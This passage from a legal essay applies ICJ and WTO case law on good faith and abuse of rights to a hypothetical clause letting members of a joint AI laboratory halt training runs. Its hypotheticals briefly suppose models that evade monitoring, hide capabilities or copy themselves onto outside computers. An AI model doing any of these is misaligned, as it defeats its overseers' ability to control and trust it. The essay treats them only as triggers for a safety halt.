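Lauterpacht returned to the subject as a judge of the Court, in a separate opinion in 1955. South Africa administered South West Africa, now Namibia, and had a legal right to disregard the General Assembly's recommendations about the territory. Lo Giacco quotes Lauterpacht's warning that a state which consistently disregards such recommendations may cross an "imperceptible line" between exercising that right and abusing it. Lauterpacht was writing only for himself, but his point about repetition would help the Laboratory's members, because repeated halts on weak grounds are easier to condemn than a single one.

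### Good faith does not create obligations

In 1986 Nicaragua sued Honduras over armed groups that it said were attacking from Honduran territory. Honduras replied that both countries were taking part in regional peace talks, known as the Contadora process, and that good faith prevented Nicaragua from going to court until the talks ended. In *Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988) the Court unanimously decided that it could hear the case. It found that the treaty giving it jurisdiction did not require Nicaragua to wait for the talks to end, and that good faith could not create such a requirement. The Court said that good faith governs how states create and perform obligations, but is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist".

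Sceptics about abuse of rights rely on this sentence, with some reason. The eight members cannot win by showing only that a halt was dishonest. They have to identify a duty in the Laboratory's agreement that must be performed in good faith, such as a duty to support approved runs. Without one, they would have to argue that good faith limits the halt power itself. The 1988 ruling does not support that argument, but it does not exclude it either, because a limit on how a state may use an existing power is different from a new obligation.

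### Greece's promise not to object

The Court has once ruled against a state, Greece, for obstructing a decision that needed every member's agreement. Greece objected to the use of the name Macedonia by its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia. In the Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to object to its neighbour's applications to join international organisations, as long as the organisation would call the country "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". NATO invites new members only by unanimous agreement, and it did not invite the country at its Bucharest summit in April 2008. The country sued Greece that November.

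In the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the judges first considered whether Greece had objected to the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia joining NATO. Greece argued that NATO holds no formal votes, so no member can cast a veto, and that the allies had made a collective decision. But in February 2008 the Greek prime minister had told parliament, "No solution means — no invitation", and after the NATO summit he told the public that the country was not joining because of Greece's veto. The Court held that Greece's promise not to object concerned its conduct and not the outcome, so the Court did not need to decide whether NATO would otherwise have issued the invitation.

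This reasoning would also apply to a member that stops AI chips by withholding a signature, as in Aarne and Petrie's design. If the member had promised not to obstruct the project, it could not defend itself by saying it had done nothing and the chips had run out of time.

Greece also claimed that the exception applied because its neighbour would call itself the Republic of Macedonia inside NATO. The Court read the exception as covering what the organisation called the country, not what the country called itself. North Macedonia had joined at least fifteen other organisations on those terms without a Greek objection. Greece further argued that the NATO treaty gave it a right, and even a duty, to judge every candidate. The Court answered that this would make Greece's promise worthless, since Greece would always have such a right. It also refused to read the promise narrowly merely because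 it limited a right that Greece would otherwise have had. This approach is more favourable to the injured side than the one the Permanent Court adopted in 1932.

Greece's public speeches were enough to prove that it had broken its promise, so North Macedonia did not need the doctrine of abuse of rights. Greece had been open about its reasons, and the Court did not need to ask whether they were honest. Bad faith came up only when Greece accused North Macedonia of not negotiating sincerely over the name. The Court required "clear and convincing evidence" for that accusation, though it allowed that the evidence could be circumstantial. It held that the diplomatic records of sixteen years without an agreement did not prove bad faith, and it rejected the accusation.

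The model clause grants a power and contains no promise. If the founders had also promised not to interrupt approved runs except for a serious safety risk, a member that halted a run over profits would be in much the same position as Greece. But the Court did not decide whether the Accord would have let Greece object for reasons unrelated to the name, because Greece did not claim to have done so. A member of the Laboratory might argue that a promise about one kind of obstruction leaves it free to obstruct for other reasons.

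The Court found by fifteen votes to one that Greece had committed a breach. The diaspora group UMD identified the dissenter as Emmanuel Roucounas, a judge ad hoc, chosen by Greece to sit in this case only. Judge Xue also dissented, but on whether the Court should hear the dispute. The Court refused North Macedonia's request for an order that Greece refrain from similar acts in future, the Croatian news site tportal (2011) reported. The judges saw no reason to suppose that Greece would repeat conduct they had declared unlawful, because they had to presume its good faith. The presumption of good faith, which protects a state from a finding of abuse, therefore also protected Greece from an order after it had lost.

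North Macedonia joined NATO in 2020, nearly twelve years after Greece blocked its invitation at the Bucharest summit, and only after agreeing to change its name. Greece got most of what it wanted from blocking the invitation, even though it lost the case. Similarly, if arbitrators only declared that a member had acted unlawfully by halting a joint AI project to gain bargaining leverage, that member might keep its larger share of the profits and consider the halt worthwhile despite the ruling.

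### France's refusal to recognise an embassy

*Equatorial Guinea v. France* involved a power much more like a halt power, because one state could refuse something on its own. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassy premises from search and seizure by the host state, but it does not specify what happens if the host refuses to accept that a building is an embassy.

French judges were investigating whether Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, had bought property in France with stolen public money. On 28 September and 3 October 2011, investigators seized his luxury cars at 42 avenue Foch, a building in Paris. On 4 October Equatorial Guinea told France that its embassy had been using the building for years, and paper signs announcing an embassy appeared there the same day. France rejected the claim a week later. It searched the building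 again in February 2012 and placed it under a court order that July. In 2017 a Paris court convicted Obiang Mangue of money laundering and ordered the building confiscated.

#### The accusation of abuse in 2018

Equatorial Guinea took France to the Court in 2016. France asked the judges to dismiss the case without examining its merits, arguing that Equatorial Guinea was abusing both its diplomatic rights and the Court's process. It accused Equatorial Guinea of turning a private home into an embassy to shield the president's son. As evidence, France had a letter of February 2012 in which the president told his French counterpart that his son had sold the building to the state because he was under pressure over his assets.

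The Court rejected France's objection by fourteen votes to one. It held that it could dismiss a case at the outset for abuse of process only in exceptional circumstances and on clear evidence. It left the alleged abuse of rights to the merits stage, because it could not decide whether Equatorial Guinea had abused a right before deciding whether Equatorial Guinea had that right.

Judge Joan Donoghue (2018) dissented, noting in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Donoghue* that the €34 million for the building went to a company that, according to the Paris court, the president's son used to pay his personal expenses. She thought that the undisputed documents already proved what Equatorial Guinea was doing, and that the Court was damaging its own integrity by letting the case continue. She objected that, under the majority's approach, conduct outside the courtroom could never make a claim inadmissible,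 however abusive.

The majority's approach would slow down a dispute over a halt. If the halting member started the arbitration itself and asked for a declaration that its halt was lawful, the eight could not get the case dismissed by arguing that the halt was an abuse. They would have to go through a full hearing on the facts, and the run might stay stopped in the meantime, at a cost of $10 million a day.

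#### The limits that the Court set in 2020

In *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020), the International Court of Justice decided that a host state may object to another state's choice of embassy building. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not expressly grant this power. The Court inferred it from the rule that states establish diplomatic relations by mutual consent, and from the difficulty a host would face without it. A host can expel a diplomat it does not want, but it has no equivalent remedy for a building. If it could not object, it would have to protect the building against its will or break off relations.

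The Court then limited the power it had just recognised. It recalled its earlier rulings, including *Djibouti v. France* (2008), that a state must use a discretionary power under a treaty reasonably and in good faith. From this, and from the Convention's aim of developing friendly relations, it concluded that an objection must be timely and not arbitrary. The objection must also not be discriminatory, because Article 47 of the Convention forbids discrimination between states. If an objection meets these conditions, the building does not become an embassy.

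France met all of them. It objected within a week and kept objecting. It had reasonable grounds, because the evidence available to it in October 2011 did not indicate that diplomats were using the building, and further searches might be necessary. Equatorial Guinea could not show that France had treated any other state differently in a comparable situation. The judges also noted that the refusal did limited harm, since Equatorial Guinea still had its recognised embassy elsewhere in Paris. France had not consulted Equatorial Guinea first, but the Convention did not require it to.

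The Court's statement that states must exercise discretionary treaty powers reasonably and in good faith is the strongest support in its case law for limits on the model clause. The statement covers such powers in general, which is hard to reconcile with Garibaldi's argument that good faith governs obligations and not rights. It was also more than the kind of passing warning Reuter described, because the Court made the validity of France's objection depend on conditions it derived from this duty.

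The conditions would protect a cautious member of the Laboratory fairly well. The Court asked whether France had reasonable grounds when it objected, not whether later events proved it right. A member that halted a run because a test result alarmed its engineers would therefore be protected even if the result turned out to be a measuring error. It would not have to consult the other eight members first, because the model clause does not require it. The minister frightened by a newspaper report lacks reasonable grounds and would probably fail the test despite being honest. Timeliness would matter if a member learned of a fault in March, let the run continue, and halted it only in June, when a vote on profits was approaching.

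The condition about discrimination is less certain, because the Court took it from a specific article. The Laboratory's agreement would need a similar article before the eight could rely on that condition directly. Without one, they could still argue that a member acted arbitrarily if it halted a partner's run over a fault it had ignored in its own runs.

The comparison calls for caution because the Court had inferred France's power from a silent text, so it was free to decide how far the power went. The founders of the Laboratory would have written the power down and added "where it considers", words that the Court did not have to interpret in this case. Failing the test also has a different consequence from an ordinary breach. An arbitrary objection by France would have had no legal effect, so the building could have become an embassy. An arbitrary halt might likewise have no legal effect,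 which would entitle the other members to restart the run. But the halting member would not therefore owe them $300 million. Under the 1988 ruling, it would owe them that sum only if it had broken an obligation.

The Court was also fairly lenient about France's reasons. It accepted, among other grounds, that an embassy at the address might obstruct a criminal investigation, which has little to do with the efficient work of diplomats. A host state may apparently use this power to protect other legitimate interests. The eight would worry if arbitrators took the same view of a halt, but the model clause leaves less room for it because it allows a halt only on safety grounds.

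#### The votes and the dissents in 2020

The judges decided by nine votes to seven that the building had never become an embassy, and by twelve votes to four that France had not breached the Convention. The votes differed because Judges Yusuf, Gaja and Sebutinde thought the building had become an embassy despite France's objection, but did not find that France had violated its protection. Judges Xue, Bhandari, Robinson and Kateka dissented on both points.

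According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions, the judges disagreed mainly about whether France had such a power, not about whether it would have limits. President Yusuf found no basis for it in the Convention and called the criteria for using it unclear. Vice-President Xue agreed that Equatorial Guinea could not impose its choice on France, but objected that the majority let France dictate the outcome instead. She thought the equality of states required the two governments to consult each other. Judge Bhandari was also concerned about leaving the discretion with one side, and preferred to ask whether the sending state had given notice and then actually used the building as an embassy.

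Judge Robinson went further and argued that if France did have a power to object, it had used that power unreasonably. He considered it arbitrary that France had sometimes claimed that it could object to a building and sometimes that its consent was necessary. At least one judge of the Court, then, would have counted it against a member that blamed a halt on a security leak one week and on the model's behaviour the next.

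The judgment did not resolve France's accusation of abuse, although the Court had said in 2018 that it would consider such arguments at the merits stage. The majority wrote only that a right to impose a building on the host could expose the host to misuse of diplomatic privileges. Judge Sebutinde thought the Court should have said explicitly that Equatorial Guinea had not abused its rights, because she saw no exceptional circumstances pointing to abuse. Two years earlier, Judge Donoghue had regarded evidence of the same conduct as conclusive proof of abuse. The two judges disagreed completely even though a president's letter explained why his government had acquired the building, and the eight members could not count on having a similar letter.

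### Invoking a treaty as a pretext

Ukraine's case against Russia under the 1948 Genocide Convention concerned whether a state breaches a treaty by invoking it dishonestly. Russia had justified its full-scale invasion of February 2022 partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Ukraine replied that the accusation was false and that Russia had abused the Convention by using the duty to prevent and punish genocide as a pretext for war. Thirty-two other states intervened in the case.

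On 2 February 2024, the Court ruled on Russia's preliminary objections and held, by twelve votes to four, that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion and about Russia's recognition of the two regions as independent states. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had made the accusation in bad faith and used it as a pretext, this would not in itself violate the articles of the Convention on which Ukraine relied. They repeated the 1988 statement that good faith is not a source of obligation. Whether the invasion was lawful depended on other rules of international law, which Russia had not consented to let the Court apply in this case.

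Lo Giacco calls this a missed opportunity, because abuse of rights was central to Ukraine's argument and the Court could have explained what the doctrine means. The criticism is fair as far as the doctrine is concerned, but the Court's difficulty was that the Genocide Convention does not give states a right to invade one another. Russia was therefore not using a power under the Convention that good faith could limit.

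A halt under the model clause is different, because the agreement does confer the power to halt. The arbitration clause covers a dispute over whether a member's halt falls within the model clause, because that dispute concerns the interpretation or application of the agreement. Ukraine's case is a closer comparison if a member invokes the agreement to justify something the agreement does not regulate. Suppose a member falsely announces that a run is dangerous and then bans the host state's exports, without halting anything. The export ban might violate a trade treaty, but arbitrators with jurisdiction over the Laboratory's agreement alone would probably have to decline to hear the host state's complaint, however dishonest the announcement was.

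The Court kept one part of Ukraine's case, its request for a declaration that no credible evidence shows it committed genocide in the two regions. Russia responded with counter-claims accusing Ukraine of breaching the same Convention, and the Court admitted them in December 2025, which prolongs the written stage of the case. Ukraine may eventually get that declaration. A state that hosts the Laboratory's computers could similarly ask arbitrators to declare that a run had not been dangerous, though the halting member would answer that the clause requires only that it considered the run dangerous.

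## The US–Shrimp ruling: judging how a right is used

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. In *United States* (1998), usually called US–Shrimp, it accepted that the United States could restrict shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, but ruled against the United States because of how it had used that right. Unlike the International Court of Justice, the Appellate Body explained its decision partly by referring to abuse of rights.

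### The turtle law

Many sea turtles drown in shrimp trawlers' nets. In 1987 the United States began to require its trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, in areas where many were dying. Two years later Congress passed Section 609 of Public Law 101-162, which barred imports of shrimp caught with equipment that might harm turtles unless the US government had certified the exporting country. A country could be certified if its fishing posed no threat to turtles or if it had a protection programme comparable to the American one.

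At first the State Department applied the ban only to fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 the US Court of International Trade ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which gave all other countries four months to adapt. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought a complaint to the WTO in October 1996.

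Howse (2002), in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*, notes that the United States chose not to contest that the ban violated Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which prohibits import bans. It relied entirely on the exceptions in Article XX. The dispute was therefore about a right to depart from an obligation that the United States did not dispute.

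### The two steps of Article XX

Article XX lists purposes for which a state may restrict trade despite the rest of the agreement, such as protecting public morals or animal life, or conserving exhaustible natural resources. Its opening paragraph, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, forbids applying such a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade. Under the Appellate Body's approach, a tribunal first asks whether the measure fits one of the listed exceptions, and then whether its application satisfies the chapeau.

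The panel began with the chapeau. It thought that a state threatens the whole trading system when it makes access to its market depend on other countries' policies. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning because many measures under Article XX impose such conditions, and a general ban on them would make most of the exceptions useless. It also objected to the order of the panel's analysis. Howse explains that a tribunal has to establish what a right is before it can judge whether a state has abused it. The International Court gave much the same reason in 2018 for postponing its consideration of France's accusation against Equatorial Guinea.

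The American ban passed the first step. The complainants argued that "exhaustible" resources meant things like petroleum and coal, not animals that reproduce, but the Appellate Body answered that a species can die out. It found the measure closely connected to the survival of turtles, since the ban exempted, for instance, farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters where turtles do not normally live. The United States had also imposed similar restrictions on its own fleet.

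Arbitrators could examine a halt under the model clause in the same order. They would first ask whether the member considered that the run created a serious safety risk. If the member did not, the halt falls outside the clause and they need not ask about abuse. US–Shrimp matters when a member has a real safety concern but uses its power unfairly. The United States argued that its conservation goal could justify treating countries differently. The Appellate Body replied that the goal counted at the first step and could not also excuse the way the United States had applied the ban.

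### Good faith in paragraphs 156 to 160

The Appellate Body explained the purpose of the chapeau in five paragraphs, beginning in paragraph 156 with the rights on each side. A member may invoke an exception, but the other members have rights under the rest of the agreement, in this case the right to export shrimp without a ban. A member that misuses an exception reduces its own obligations and weakens the other members' rights, and if the misuse is serious enough, the obligation becomes optional. But the right to invoke the exception must not become illusory either.

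The drafting history supports paragraph 157 of the ruling, which treats each exception as limited and conditional. The American draft of 1946 set out the exceptions without conditions. Britain proposed adding conditions "in order to prevent abuse of the exceptions", and the other negotiators generally agreed.

Paragraph 158 is the most useful passage for supporters of abuse of rights. In it, the Appellate Body calls the chapeau "but one expression of the principle of good faith", a general principle that "controls the exercise of rights by states". One application is abuse of rights (*abus de droit*), which requires a state to use a right reasonably when that use affects matters covered by a treaty obligation. A member that uses its right abusively violates both the other members' rights and its own obligation. The Appellate Body took this test from Cheng's 1953 book.

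Paragraph 159 describes the tribunal's task as finding a "line of equilibrium" between the right to invoke an exception and the rights of the other members, so that neither cancels the other. Where the line falls depends on the type of measure and the facts of the case. Paragraph 160 adds that a state can abuse an exception through the detailed rules it writes, or by arbitrarily applying rules that look fair. The chapeau therefore covers procedure as well as substance.

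On this basis the Appellate Body found that the United States had discriminated both unjustifiably and arbitrarily. It did not find that the United States had acted in bad faith, and did not decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The United States kept the ban but in July 1999 issued new guidelines for applying it. Malaysia complained again, but the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2001) accepted the revised scheme. Together, the two rulings indicate how much a state has to change to stay within its right.

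### Equal treatment of similar runs

The fourteen countries near the United States had three years to introduce turtle excluder devices, while the complainants had four months. The United States also made far greater efforts to transfer the technology to the fourteen. It said the later deadline was shorter because the devices had improved in the meantime. This did not persuade the WTO Appellate Body, because governments still had to pass regulations and equip their fleets, and India alone estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States also could not blame its own court for the deadline, since a state is responsible for the acts of its judiciary.

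Suppose the Laboratory has two training runs, one in the United States and one in Japan, and the same test shows that both models can evade monitoring. Japan halts the American run and lets its own continue. Under a treaty with a chapeau, this would be a clear case of discrimination. The model clause does not forbid discrimination, but the difference in treatment would still suggest that Japan did not believe its stated reason, because a government that considered the fault dangerous would normally have stopped both runs. Japan would be responsible even if a Japanese court had ordered the halt.

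The comparison works only if the runs are alike in ways that affect safety. In *The Chapeau of the General Exceptions in the WTO GATT and GATS* (2015), a critical article, Bartels similarly argues that whether the "same conditions" prevail in two countries depends on the objective of the trade measure. For a halt, the relevant conditions would include the amount of computation, the test results and the security of the data centre, but not which member hosts the run or how that member votes. If the Laboratory trains only one model at a time, the other members would have to compare the halted run with earlier ones, and the member that halted it could answer that it has since learned more about the danger.

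A member might also have a good reason, unrelated to safety, for unequal treatment. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres help spread malaria and dengue fever, but exempted tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. In 2007 the WTO ruled against Brazil because the reason for the exemption had no rational connection with health. Bartels thinks this is too strict because exceptions to a rule often serve a different purpose from the rule. If a defence treaty obliged a member of the Laboratory to keep an ally's run going, the WTO's ruling would count against that exemption, but Bartels would let the member try to justify it.

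### Consultation before and after a halt

The WTO Appellate Body also gave heavy weight to the United States' failure to negotiate with the complainants. The United States had negotiated a regional turtle treaty, the Inter-American Convention, which five other countries signed. But it proposed no agreement to any of the complainants until after those negotiations ended in September 1996, months after the ban had begun to apply to them. Section 609 itself instructed the State Department to open negotiations with all the relevant governments as soon as possible. The Appellate Body took the Convention as proof that the United States had a reasonable alternative to an import ban, which is normally the most severe trade measure.

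Howse disagrees with the many commentators who concluded that a state has to negotiate before it restricts trade on its own. In his reading, the United States was at fault for negotiating seriously with some countries and not with others, and owed the complainants only as much effort as it had given its neighbours. If he is right, a state that negotiated with nobody would not have violated the chapeau on this ground.

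The 2001 ruling mostly supports Howse. The WTO Appellate Body asked whether the United States had since made a comparable effort with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. It found that sending them possible elements of a treaty in October 1998 and taking part in meetings in Sabah, Perth and Kuantan was enough. It did not require the United States to conclude a treaty, because any country in the talks could then have vetoed American compliance with WTO law. But it accepted the ban only as long as the United States continued its serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement. That condition gives negotiation somewhat more weight than Howse's reading suggests.

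A duty to consult before a halt does not carry over well to AI, because turtle populations decline over years, while a training run might pass a dangerous point overnight. The International Court did not impose such a duty on France either. The case for consultation is stronger after the run has stopped. Suppose a member halts a run without warning and then refuses for the rest of the month to meet the other members' engineers. If a meeting was possible on the fourth day, the other eight members might accept the $30 million cost of the first three days and complain only about the $270 million cost of the remaining twenty-seven.

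The duty could only require a member to talk with its partners, not to reach agreement, because a member that needed their consent to continue a halt would lose the power the model clause gives it. The 2001 ruling also rejected the panel's suggestion that a rich and influential country owes more good faith than others. By analogy, New Zealand would have to make as serious an effort as the United States to explain and resolve a halt.

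### Flexibility about how to remove the risk

Section 609 required exporting countries to have a programme comparable to the American one. In practice, US officials accepted only a programme that was essentially the same, without considering whether it suited local conditions. They also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the crews had used the same devices as American boats and so posed no greater danger to turtles. The WTO Appellate Body took this refusal as a sign that the United States was more concerned with making other countries adopt its rules than with saving turtles.

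Under the 1999 guidelines, a country could be certified without using turtle excluder devices if its own programme was comparably effective. The WTO Appellate Body thought this flexible enough. Malaysia objected that the guidelines did not account for its circumstances, because turtles in its waters died in nets meant for fish, not shrimp. The Appellate Body replied that a state need not write special provisions for every exporter, and that Malaysia had not applied for certification. As Howse points out, the ruling let exporting countries choose their own methods without requiring the United States to accept less protection for turtles.

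For the Laboratory, flexibility matters most in the terms for restarting a run. Suppose a member halts a run because the model's weights are too easy to steal, and insists that the Laboratory buy a security system made by one of that member's companies. The Laboratory offers a different system, which independent testers find equally hard to break into. If the member refuses that system without giving a safety reason, it looks more interested in the sale than in security.

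This test applies to a joint AI project better than the others do because it depends on the purpose of the halt power, which the model clause states, and needs no separate rule against discrimination. Its weakness is that it may be hard to establish that an alternative is equally effective. Experts agreed that turtle excluder devices worked when crews installed them properly, but if a member fears that a model is hiding its capabilities, engineers may honestly disagree about whether any test would reveal them. Arbitrators could still ask whether the member had examined the alternative at all, which the American officials had failed to do.

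### Reasons, hearings and review

The procedure for certifying countries was very informal. A government had no formal opportunity to answer arguments against it, received no written reasons for the decision and could not appeal. The State Department did not notify countries it had refused, which at the time included Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia, so they had to notice that they were missing from the published list. In the 1999 guidelines, the State Department promised to tell a country why it seemed likely to be refused, suggest how it could qualify and consider any further information it supplied.

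The legal basis for these procedural requirements is less secure. The WTO Appellate Body relied partly on Article X:3 of the GATT, which requires states to administer their trade rules impartially and reasonably and to provide for review of customs decisions. Bartels argues that the chapeau itself does not regulate procedure. In his view, "arbitrary" discrimination means discrimination for which a state has no rationale, and a badly run procedure does not necessarily put one country's goods at a disadvantage. If he is right, the other members of the Laboratory would need another source for a right to reasons or a hearing, and the model clause does not provide one.

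How far fair procedure applies to a joint AI project also depends on how a member stops the work. Certification was a yearly decision that officials could prepare in advance. The periodic firmware approvals that Aarne and Petrie describe are similar, since an approver that intends to withhold its signature has time to warn the others and hear their answer. A member using a kill switch in an emergency may not have time for a hearing, but it can give its reasons within a few days. Requiring it to do so would not delay the halt, and would make it harder for the member to invent a different justification once arbitration begins.

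### The objection that the chapeau is written text

Sceptics can object that the Appellate Body was applying the treaty's express words. The chapeau prohibits arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, and the model clause contains no such words. The drafting history strengthens the objection, because Britain had little reason to propose a paragraph against abuse of the exceptions if good faith already prevented it. Founders who wrote a halt clause even five years after the Appellate Body's report would know how to add similar conditions, and arbitrators might infer that they had left them out on purpose. The words "where it considers" also have a closer parallel in the GATT's security exception, which has no chapeau.

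The Appellate Body called the chapeau one expression of a general principle. If so, the principle exists independently of the chapeau and also applies to treaties that lack one. States often write down duties that would bind them anyway, as they did with good faith in the Vienna Convention, so a written rule does not prove that there was no unwritten one.

This reply has some force, but the passage it relies on is narrower than it looks. Immediately after describing abuse of rights, the WTO Appellate Body said that its task was to interpret the language of the chapeau, with general principles as additional guidance. The United States would probably have lost even if the Appellate Body had not mentioned the doctrine. WTO rules also forbid rulings that add to members' obligations, so the Appellate Body needed a written basis for its decision. It also cited the International Court's 1988 judgment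 in Nicaragua's case against Honduras, in which the Court said that good faith does not create obligations by itself.

The Appellate Body was also describing rights whose use affects an existing treaty obligation. The United States had such an obligation under Article XI, so the comparison is close only if the Laboratory's agreement obliges its members to support approved runs. If it does not, the other eight members can cite only a general statement by another organisation's tribunal, which arbitrators may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

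US–Shrimp is respectable authority for the general principle that a state must use a treaty right reasonably even if the treaty does not say so. Its specific tests deserve less weight here, because the Appellate Body compared deadlines and negotiating efforts in detail to apply the word "discrimination", which the model clause does not contain.

### Whether arbitrators should balance interests

Bartels thinks the "line of equilibrium" is a misleading metaphor that lawyers should abandon. It could suggest that arbitrators should weigh the safety benefits of a halt against the harm to the other members. Bartels traces the metaphor to Cheng, who developed his test while discussing the *North Atlantic Coast Fisheries* arbitration of 1910. The United States had a treaty right for its fishermen to work in British waters, and the arbitrators had to decide whether Britain could still regulate fishing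 there. They allowed regulations that were appropriate or necessary to protect the fishery, if they were fair between local and American fishermen.

Bartels points out that the arbitrators did not weigh British interests against American ones. Britain kept its right to regulate, provided only that it did not regulate unnecessarily or discriminate unfairly. Howse likewise finds that the Appellate Body in US–Shrimp did not compare the ban's environmental benefits with its harm to trade. Despite its language about balance, the Appellate Body examined whether the American measure suited its purpose and whether the United States had treated other countries fairly.

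The choice between these approaches would matter greatly to the Laboratory. If arbitrators weighed costs against benefits, the $300 million lost in a thirty-day halt would count against the member, and the most expensive runs would be the legally riskiest for it to stop. Under Bartels's approach, they would ask whether the member could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way, for example by disconnecting the model from the internet while the computation continued. Bartels would also require the complaining side to identify the alternative. This suits a safety power better, because a member facing an unfamiliar danger would not have to prove that nothing else could have worked.

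Bartels also rejects the Appellate Body's practice of examining a measure's contents under the listed exceptions and its application under the chapeau. He argues that both parts of Article XX test the same conduct and that both can prevent abuse. His reading would make the ruling easier to apply to a halt, which is often a single decision with no general law or guidelines behind it.

Bartels also considers it at best an open question whether arbitrary discrimination between states is an "abuse" if nobody acted in bad faith. The United States lost because its scheme was rigid and uneven, not because it had lied about wanting to protect turtles. That makes the ruling less useful against the member that halts a run to gain a larger share of the profits. The chapeau's ban on disguised restrictions best fits a dishonest halt, but the Appellate Body did not rule on it.

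Bartels considers a restriction disguised when a legitimate purpose conceals an improper one, even if the state has both. He leaves open whether any improper purpose is enough or it must be the main one. A member of the Laboratory could easily have mixed motives. Its engineers might worry about a run while its finance ministry welcomes the chance to renegotiate. If any improper purpose made a halt unlawful, a member with a financial dispute could hardly ever use its safety power without risk. Asking which purpose was decisive would be harder for arbitrators, but it would not punish a member for stopping a dangerous run because it also benefited.

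### The present state of WTO appeals

The Appellate Body cannot currently resolve these questions because it has no members. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows trade negotiations, reports that Colombia, on behalf of 130 countries, keeps proposing to fill all seven vacant seats. The United States has blocked the selection process 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The EU said in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (European External Action Service, 2026) that the WTO had not guaranteed binding two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019.

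Governments still bring cases to the WTO. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties on 24 November 2026. But a losing state can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no sitting members, and the panel's report does not become binding while the appeal is pending. The United States has appealed a panel report on tax credits, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles; US appeals tax credits*, a WTO summary reposted by SUFE, a Shanghai university. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, and SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US in olives* reports that several of them urged others to join.

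Arbitrators can still cite the 1998 and 2001 rulings, and the Laboratory's arbitration clause would not depend on the WTO. But the WTO fills Appellate Body seats by consensus, which has allowed one member to stop the body from working by withholding its agreement. If the Laboratory's founders also had to agree unanimously on each arbitrator, a founder that had halted a run could prevent anyone from judging the halt.

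## Halt clauses that leave the judgement to the halting state

Arbitrators who do get to judge a halt will begin with the wording of the halt clause, because it determines how much of the halting member's decision they may examine. The Laboratory's founders could grant the same power in three ways:

1. Any founding member may suspend a training run.
2. Any founding member may suspend a training run where continuing it creates a serious safety risk.
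3. Any founding member may suspend a training run where it considers that continuing it creates a serious safety risk.

Suppose a member halts a run for thirty days after a test suggests that the model can copy itself onto outside computers. Engineers later find that the test was faulty and that the model cannot do this.

The first wording sets no condition, so the mistake is irrelevant. Arbitrators could ask only whether the member acted in good faith, and even that would be difficult to judge because the clause doesn't state what the power is for. A member that halted a run to get more money could reply that the founders had given it an unconditional veto.

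On a strict reading of the second wording, the member had no right to halt because there was no risk, and its honesty is no defence. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has applied this kind of wording strictly. American treaties with Nicaragua and Iran allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. In 1986 and 2003 the ICJ decided for itself whether American measures were necessary, and found that they were not. In the 1986 case it pointed out that the security exception in the GATT, unlike the treaty with Nicaragua, covers action that a state "considers necessary".

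Under the third wording, which the model clause uses, the faulty test makes no difference as long as the member believed the result.

Drafters sometimes use both of the last two wordings in a single article. *Declaration of Judge Keith* (2008) quotes an example from a 1986 convention on legal assistance between France and Djibouti. Under Article 2, a state may refuse assistance if it considers that helping is likely to harm its essential interests. It may also refuse if the offence is not punishable in both countries, a condition that does not depend on the state's opinion.

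### France's unexplained refusal

The ICJ applied that article in *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), usually called *Djibouti v. France*. In November 2004 Djibouti asked France for its file on Bernard Borrel, a French judge who had died in Djibouti in 1995. The investigating judge in Paris, Sophie Clément, refused because the file contained declassified notes from the French intelligence services.

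The ICJ (2008) accepted that Article 2 gave France "a very considerable discretion", but held that France still had to use it in good faith, for reasons the article allows. Protecting intelligence was one of those reasons. The Court could not tell from Clément's decision why she had not released even part of the file. It relied on France's later explanation that sensitive information ran through the whole file, and did not assess how likely the harm was.

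France lost only on Article 17 of the convention, which required reasons for any refusal. The French ambassador's letter of June 2005 had merely expressed regret that France could not comply, and Djibouti learned the reasons in July 2007, from France's written pleadings. The Court added that citing Article 2 alone would not have been enough either. France kept its right to refuse despite the breach. According to the ICJ's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), a summary of the judgment, the finding against France was Djibouti's only remedy.

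The model clause has no equivalent of Article 17, so a member that halted a run without explanation would not breach the clause, though it would be unwise to do so. The ICJ observed that giving reasons helps a state to show its good faith and lets the other side change its request to avoid the obstacle. Similarly, the Laboratory's engineers need a description of a fault before they can repair it.

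Judge Keith agreed with the outcome but thought that the Court should have examined Clément's reasons more closely. In his view, a state must use a power for the purpose it was given for and ignore irrelevant factors. Clément had complained that Djibouti's own investigation looked like an abuse of process and that a Djiboutian official had ignored a summons. Neither complaint concerned France's essential interests. She also had not explained why France could not withhold the twenty-five sensitive documents, about fifty pages, and send the rest of the thirty-five volumes. Keith maintained that these criticisms concerned only how France had used the power, not its assessment of the harm.

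Under this approach, arbitrators could ask whether a member had mixed a grievance about profits into its safety reasons, and whether it had considered stopping only part of the run. If the member failed the test, the run would not automatically restart. Keith thought that France would have had to take the decision again, properly, rather than hand over the file.

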